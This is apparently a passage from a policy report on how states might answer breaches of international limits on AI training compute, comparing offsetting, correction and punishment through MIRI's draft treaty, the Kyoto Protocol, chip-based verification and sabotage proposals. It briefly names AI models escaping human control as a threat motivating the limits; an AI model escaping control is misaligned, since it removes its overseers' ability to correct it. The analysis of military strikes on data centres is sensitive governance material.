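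An offset to a shared danger has to reduce the danger. A could repair the software flaws that the model can exploit, improve its detection of new diseases, or stockpile vaccines and protective equipment. Such defences are useful even if B has hidden a copy of the weights, and A can begin them before it is sure what B has done. They work less well against a model that escapes human control, because nobody knows in advance what it would try. Deleting the weights and any models distilled from them is the more direct remedy for that threat. But A cannot delete B's files by itself, so this remedy lacks one of the main attractions of offsetting, which is that the injured state can restore its safety without the violator's cooperation.

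A single limit can also serve both purposes. MIRI proposes its ceiling mainly because it fears that humans could lose control of AI. It also notes that a halt would reduce other risks, including geopolitical destabilisation, and that people who do not share its main fear might still support one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Two governments could therefore sign the same text for different reasons and not find out until one of them breaks it.

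Once B has trained the model, reducing the danger from it and removing B's lead can require opposite measures. A could help B protect the model from theft, which would make both countries safer but leave B's lead intact. A could instead demand a copy of the weights, which would remove the lead but give thieves a second place to steal them from. Withholding chips to slow B's next project conflicts less with either aim, because it reduces the lead without creating another dangerous model. B could also forgo an amount of later training equal to the forbidden run. Neither measure would make the existing model safer, and both depend on A having chips to withhold or some other way to persuade B.

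If matching is A's only way to catch up quickly, its decision depends on how dangerous it thinks the models are. Suppose A would lose 30 units by remaining behind and 1,000 in a catastrophe. If each model carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, matching adds about 10 units to A's expected loss from a catastrophe but avoids the 30-unit loss from remaining behind, so A should match. At 5 per cent, matching adds about 48 units, so A should accept being behind. The two losses are equal at a risk of about 3 per cent.

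Those figures are invented, but experts' estimates of the risk from advanced AI differ by far more, so officials who agree on every fact about B's run could still disagree about whether to match it. Officials who want to build the model anyway also have a reason to call the risk small, and B has a reason to warn A that a second model would be reckless, since B wants to keep its lead.

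## Which purpose fits which breach of an AI limit

If A cannot measure B's gain, and would add to the danger by matching it, A needs another way to respond. Several groups have drafted AI agreements or strategies that include one. These documents describe detection in much more detail than enforcement and seldom state what a response should achieve, but their wording usually indicates the purpose.

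### How the proposals would treat a violator

Under MIRI's agreement, a state facing a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI based the procedure, allows ten days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the council finds a violation, it can act to "prevent dangerous AI activities or reprimand" the violator. It can require closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what MIRI calls Protective Actions.

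Preventing is corrective, and reprimanding is at least mildly punitive. But the purpose of these measures depends on their amounts and end dates, which MIRI does not specify. The council could take 10,000 of B's chips permanently, or only until inspectors confirm that B has deleted its model. It would have to choose during a dispute, perhaps with the accused state as a member. Inspecting a suspected site also requires the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council approve inspections.

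Protective Actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, a state must first try milder measures such as sanctions and visa bans. The actions must be "necessary and proportionate" to preventing the forbidden activity, so their scale depends on what is needed to stop the violator. The acting state must publish its conditions for stopping, and must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is over.

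These terms are corrective, yet MIRI's commentary calls the "deterrence regime" core to the agreement's effectiveness. A strike on a training run in progress can serve both correction and deterrence, because it stops the run and destroys expensive equipment. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 10,000 H100s would cost over $300 million. The two purposes are harder to reconcile once a run is finished. If B trains its model, learns what it can, deletes the weights and invites inspectors in, the threat has arguably ended, and A has no grounds for a Protective Action. Any penalty would have to come from the council.

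The annotated draft treaty also presumes that unauthorised training above the limit aims at superintelligence, so A would not have to prove B's motive before using force. This is convenient in an emergency but alarming if a developer has merely miscounted. Both texts use the language of punishment most plainly for individuals. Each state would have to punish people who do banned research, with penalties that are "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and "a sufficient deterrent". Those two standards conflict when a minor offence is hard to detect, because deterring it may require a harsher penalty than is proportionate.

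Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose giving a network of national AI safety institutes "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". Such a pause is corrective and depends on the danger, whether or not anyone is to blame.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how a state should respond to inconclusive evidence. It can ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or staff more intensively, then ask to see material that inspectors would normally leave confidential, such as training code. In extreme cases it can demand that the other state turn off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation. Finally, it can apply a penalty "in part or with some probability", so that a state cannot split a significant violation into a series of ambiguous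 ones.

The investigations gather proof, the shutdown keeps any gain from growing in the meantime, and the partial penalty deters. If A punishes only when it is 90 per cent sure of a violation, it will never respond to a series of incidents that each leave it 40 per cent sure. If the full penalty is 100, A could instead impose 40 each time, but this would sometimes penalize honest states. If a cheating state causes such an incident in half of all years and an honest one in a tenth, the cheating state's penalties would average 20 a year and the honest state's 4. Cheating would therefore add only 16 a year to a state's average penalty.

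*Part III* of a study of hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses devices on AI chips that let a state prove how it has used the chips. In one version of the scheme, the devices only verify, and a state that breaks the rules must expect the others to retaliate, "likely including ceasing to verify and comply themselves." This blunter approach deters violations by threatening to end the agreement.

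Their model shows when that is enough. They value the agreement at 1 and both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. If winning is worth *W*, a race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and the first state to defect wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability *q*, then defecting pays when

*W*(1 − *d*)*q* > 1

If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent, a state needs about a 74 per cent chance of winning before it gains by defecting. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep its chance well below that, because the other side would start racing immediately. But if *W* is 2, a 56 per cent chance is enough. They also concede that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing more tempting than the model implies.

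A threat to end the agreement is also too large for a small breach. Aarne and Petrie suggest that after a minor violation the two sides could recover if the violator temporarily accepted more intrusive inspections. This response is corrective, and A badly needs the inspections because a violator with one secret data centre may have others.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an approach that does not depend on an agreement. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds, by means ranging from covert hacking to attacks on data centres. They think this prospect can deter states from trying. The approach resembles offsetting because it denies a state the advantage it sought, but nobody has to measure the gain because the sabotage prevents it.

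Critics of sabotage mainly object that a government cannot tell exactly how close a rival's project is to success, so it might act too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. Supporters reply that rivals do not need a perfect view, because frontier projects require large data centres and many staff. They add that governments can agree beforehand on what would provoke sabotage and begin with its mildest forms. This reply is reasonable for a training run on 10,000 chips but weaker for research by a small team, and it will weaken further if developers need fewer chips each year.

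Two proposals from late 2026 aim to make restraint worthwhile. In one of them, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) wants the two governments to agree on warning signs, such as AI doing more AI research by itself or an unusual rise in computing, that would lead developers to slow or pause specified work. Cheating would have to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the rational choice. Wagman formerly chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and governments fighting money laundering also have to deter violations they often miss. Her standard is deterrence, which a large enough combination of offsets and penalties could achieve.

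In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The United States would apply this pressure before an agreement. If it worked, the United States would presumably relax the pressure, and could threaten to restore it after a violation.

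Most of these responses would stop a violator or pressure it to stop. None comes with a schedule from which a state could know in advance how much it will lose for an overrun of a given size.

### Paying back an overrun

A tax authority that discovers an underpayment collects the missing tax, usually with interest and sometimes with a penalty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this with seizing illicit chips and fining data centres after a violation. The paper does not set a rate, but the parties to the Kyoto Protocol did.

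The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gases that industrialised countries could emit from 2008 to 2012. After the final review, a country over its limit had 100 days to buy spare allowances from others. If it was still over, it would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next period's allowance for every excess tonne. One tonne of this deduction offset the excess, and the other 0.3 was a punishment. As corrective measures, the country also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and could not sell allowances until its eligibility was restored. One rule thus served all three purposes, and every government could work out the consequences beforehand.

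The punishment was mild, since repaying 1.3 tonnes for each tonne over five years is equivalent to annual interest of about 5.4 per cent. A government that expected the cost of cleaner technology to fall faster than that could have gained by emitting now and repaying later.

A more serious weakness was that a country could escape the deduction by leaving the protocol, as Canada did. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose well above it. In December 2011 it gave notice that it was leaving. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of staying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the period ended, so Canada never faced the deduction. It might have left anyway, since its government had long disliked the protocol and the United States had never joined. A country could also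 escape without leaving. Japan and Russia stayed in but took no target for the second period, so they had no allowance from which to deduct any debt.

The rule has a further problem when it is applied to B. B's excess was 4 × 10^24 operations, so it would owe 5.2 × 10^24. Kyoto limited a country's total emissions, whereas MIRI's ceiling limits each training run and allows any number of them. If A tried to deduct the debt from B's next run, it would exceed that run's whole allowance more than five times over. B would have to repay in some other form:

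| Form of repayment at 1.3 times | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size training runs that B gives up | 5.2 | B may not have wanted that many |
| Time for which 10,000 chips stand idle | 15 days | Far shorter than the lead B may have gained |
| Rent for those chips at $2 an hour | $7 million | Trivial for a government |
| Months without training new models | 14 | Depends on a disputed estimate of the lead |

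The first three forms make up for the operations B used, but not for what B gained from them. Five runs of 10^24 operations do not produce a model as good as one run of 5 × 10^24, so giving up five small runs does not cancel the benefit of one large one. The last form comes closest to an offset, because it adds a three-month penalty to the estimated 11 months that B gained. But other plausible rates of progress put the gain anywhere from 10 to 23 months, and if B's researchers kept improving their methods during the pause, B could still be ahead when it ended.

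A factor of 1.3 is also too low for violations that are easy to hide. If the effort of cheating offsets a tenth of the gain, as in the earlier example, full repayment at a factor of 1.3 deters cheating only when A catches at least 69 per cent of overruns. If A catches only half, the factor has to exceed 1.8. Kyoto's negotiators could choose a low factor because countries reported their emissions every year and expert teams reviewed the reports.

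Collecting the debt might be easier than it was under Kyoto. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that work only with a signed operating licence, which the other parties could withhold until B had repaid. To prevent abuse, they suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. But if B were one of those states, it could license its own chips and ignore the debt.

### A small overrun that B reports

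None of these proposals matches purposes to kinds of breach. The recommendations below are this report's own analysis. They apply the arguments and cases above to four breaches by B.

Suppose a developer in B miscounts and trains a model with 1.05 × 10^24 operations, and B reports the mistake. A knows nearly everything it needs to, because the draft treaty requires the developer to submit its training code and an estimate of the compute before any run this large, and inspectors can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If methods improve sixfold a year, the extra 5 per cent is worth about ten days of progress.

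B can also undo almost all of it by deleting the finished model and going back to the last checkpoint below the ceiling. Correction should therefore be the main purpose. *Article IV* of the draft treaty already requires a state that discovers an overrun to report it and to halt the run if it is still going. It should also require the state to delete whatever the overrun produced.

Payback suits a breach of this size well. B would owe 6.5 × 10^22 operations, so its developer's next run could use at most 9.35 × 10^23. That is a small inconvenience, but it gives developers a reason to count carefully.

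The best argument against leniency is that B could overrun the limit habitually. If every developer in B overran by 5 per cent and apologised, B would in effect have a higher ceiling than A. B might also cheat in secret and report the run only when it expected exposure. A can keep a running total and raise the rate for repeated overruns, and it can limit leniency to reports that arrive before anyone has asked questions. But it should not penalise honest reports so heavily that B does better by hiding overruns. If B has an even chance of hiding an overrun and would lose 100 if caught, its expected loss from hiding is 50, so it has to lose less than that by reporting honestly.

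### A secret run found after completion

Now suppose A discovers B's run of 5 × 10^24 operations one month after the run ended. Records from the chips or the power supply may show the operation count. A whistleblower could reveal who ordered the run and why. Baker and colleagues point out that many kinds of employee would know about such a violation, including the researchers, the officials who approved it, the data-centre staff and anyone who tampered with the monitoring equipment. Tampering would be strong evidence that the breach was deliberate. A would still not know how capable the model is or how many copies exist.

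B can stop running the model on a large scale and delete the copies it admits to having. If A asks only for that, B keeps what its researchers learned and faces no penalty, and other governments will notice. If A tries to offset the gain, it has to match a gain that could be worth anything from no time at all to more than a year. Punishment should therefore be the main purpose where the limit mainly protects a balance between the two states. The other two purposes, restoring compliance and offsetting the gain, deter least in a case like this, where the breach was deliberate and easy to hide and B can keep part of what it gained.

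A should still leave B a reason to delete the model, which it can do by making part of the penalty reversible. For example, it could bar B from buying advanced chips for three years and promise to lift the last two once inspectors have confirmed the deletion and searched for other hidden sites. The first year, which B loses whatever it does, has to hurt B more than the knowledge it keeps is worth. A can only estimate that worth, but an overestimate does less harm here than in an uncertain case, because A has already established that B is guilty.

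The strongest objection is that a punished state is less likely to admit inspectors. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, which ended in full compliance, the United States withheld a treaty that Gorbachev wanted and did not insist on a further penalty. If B's model endangers everyone, deleting it quickly matters more than deterring future violations. Correction should then come first, and A should be willing to give up even the fixed year if B deletes the model within days and proves it as far as anyone can. Because this would weaken deterrence, A should do it only if it really believes the model is dangerous.

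### A run still in progress

An unfinished training run is the easiest breach to undo, because B has gained little from it so far, but it is also the hardest to confirm. A may see that a data centre in B is using far more power than its declared work requires, without knowing whether the chips are training a forbidden model or doing something harmless.

On 10,000 chips, B's run would reach the ceiling after about three days and finish after two weeks. If A complains on day 3, MIRI's procedure gives B until day 8 to explain. If the council then acts at once, inspectors can enter on day 9, since B has 24 hours to admit them. By then the run has used three times the permitted compute and has five days left.

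A should seek correction first, starting with a temporary halt before it has proof. Stopping 10,000 chips for a week would cost B about $3.4 million at $2 an hour per chip, a small price for settling the question if the suspicion is wrong. A could offer to pay it in that case, which would make a halt easier for B to accept and discourage A from demanding one frivolously. The demand should cover only the suspected cluster, because turning off all of B's AI computing would cost far more and look like an attack on its economy. If inspectors find a forbidden run, B should delete the unfinished model, including every checkpoint above the ceiling.

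An advocate of punishment would rightly object, as Iklé did, that under restoration B risks almost nothing by trying. A should therefore penalize concealment later, under rules both sides already know. It should not make new threats while the run continues, because B may then prefer to finish and bargain with a completed model.

If B refuses to halt, sabotage could gain time. But A should require much stronger evidence for sabotage than for requesting a pause, because a mistaken pause costs a few million dollars while a mistaken attack could start a war.

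### An open renunciation of the limit

In the last case, B announces that it will no longer observe the ceiling. A has no doubt about B's intentions but does not know how large the next run will be or when it will start. B may not have gained anything yet.

The draft treaty requires a state to give twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During that year it must put its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment under international control, or disable them. A state that leaves because it wants to train larger models is unlikely to do either. Still, any notice it gives would help A, as Canada's year of notice could have helped the other parties if they had wanted to prepare a response.

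Offsetting should come first here. Correction requires B to want something that A can withhold, and B has just shown that it values freedom from the limit more than the agreement. The United States tried to bring Russia back to the INF Treaty and New START and failed both times. Punishment faces the same difficulty, and B may have already taken the penalty into account when it decided to leave. But A can protect itself without B's agreement, particularly if it has prepared as the Joint Chiefs demanded in 1963, by keeping its researchers, training code and chips ready.

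If the limit protects a balance, A could announce that it will train models as capable as B's but no more so, and will return to the ceiling when B does. If the models themselves are dangerous, A should keep to the ceiling along with the remaining parties, deny B whatever chips it can, and spend heavily on defences.

One objection is that this makes leaving too easy. A ban on chip sales partly answers that objection, because it slows B's next project and costs B money, and A can keep the ban in place for as long as B stays out. A more serious objection applies if B's models could cause a catastrophe everywhere, because there may then be no adequate defence, and only stopping B would make A safe. The draft treaty therefore keeps Protective Actions available against states that have withdrawn.

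The objection is sound if the danger is as great as MIRI believes, but attacking a nuclear-armed state could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose a strike on B's data centres would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe from B's models, but has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear war that A considers just as bad. A should then strike only if it believes the risk from B's models would be above 20 per cent without a strike.
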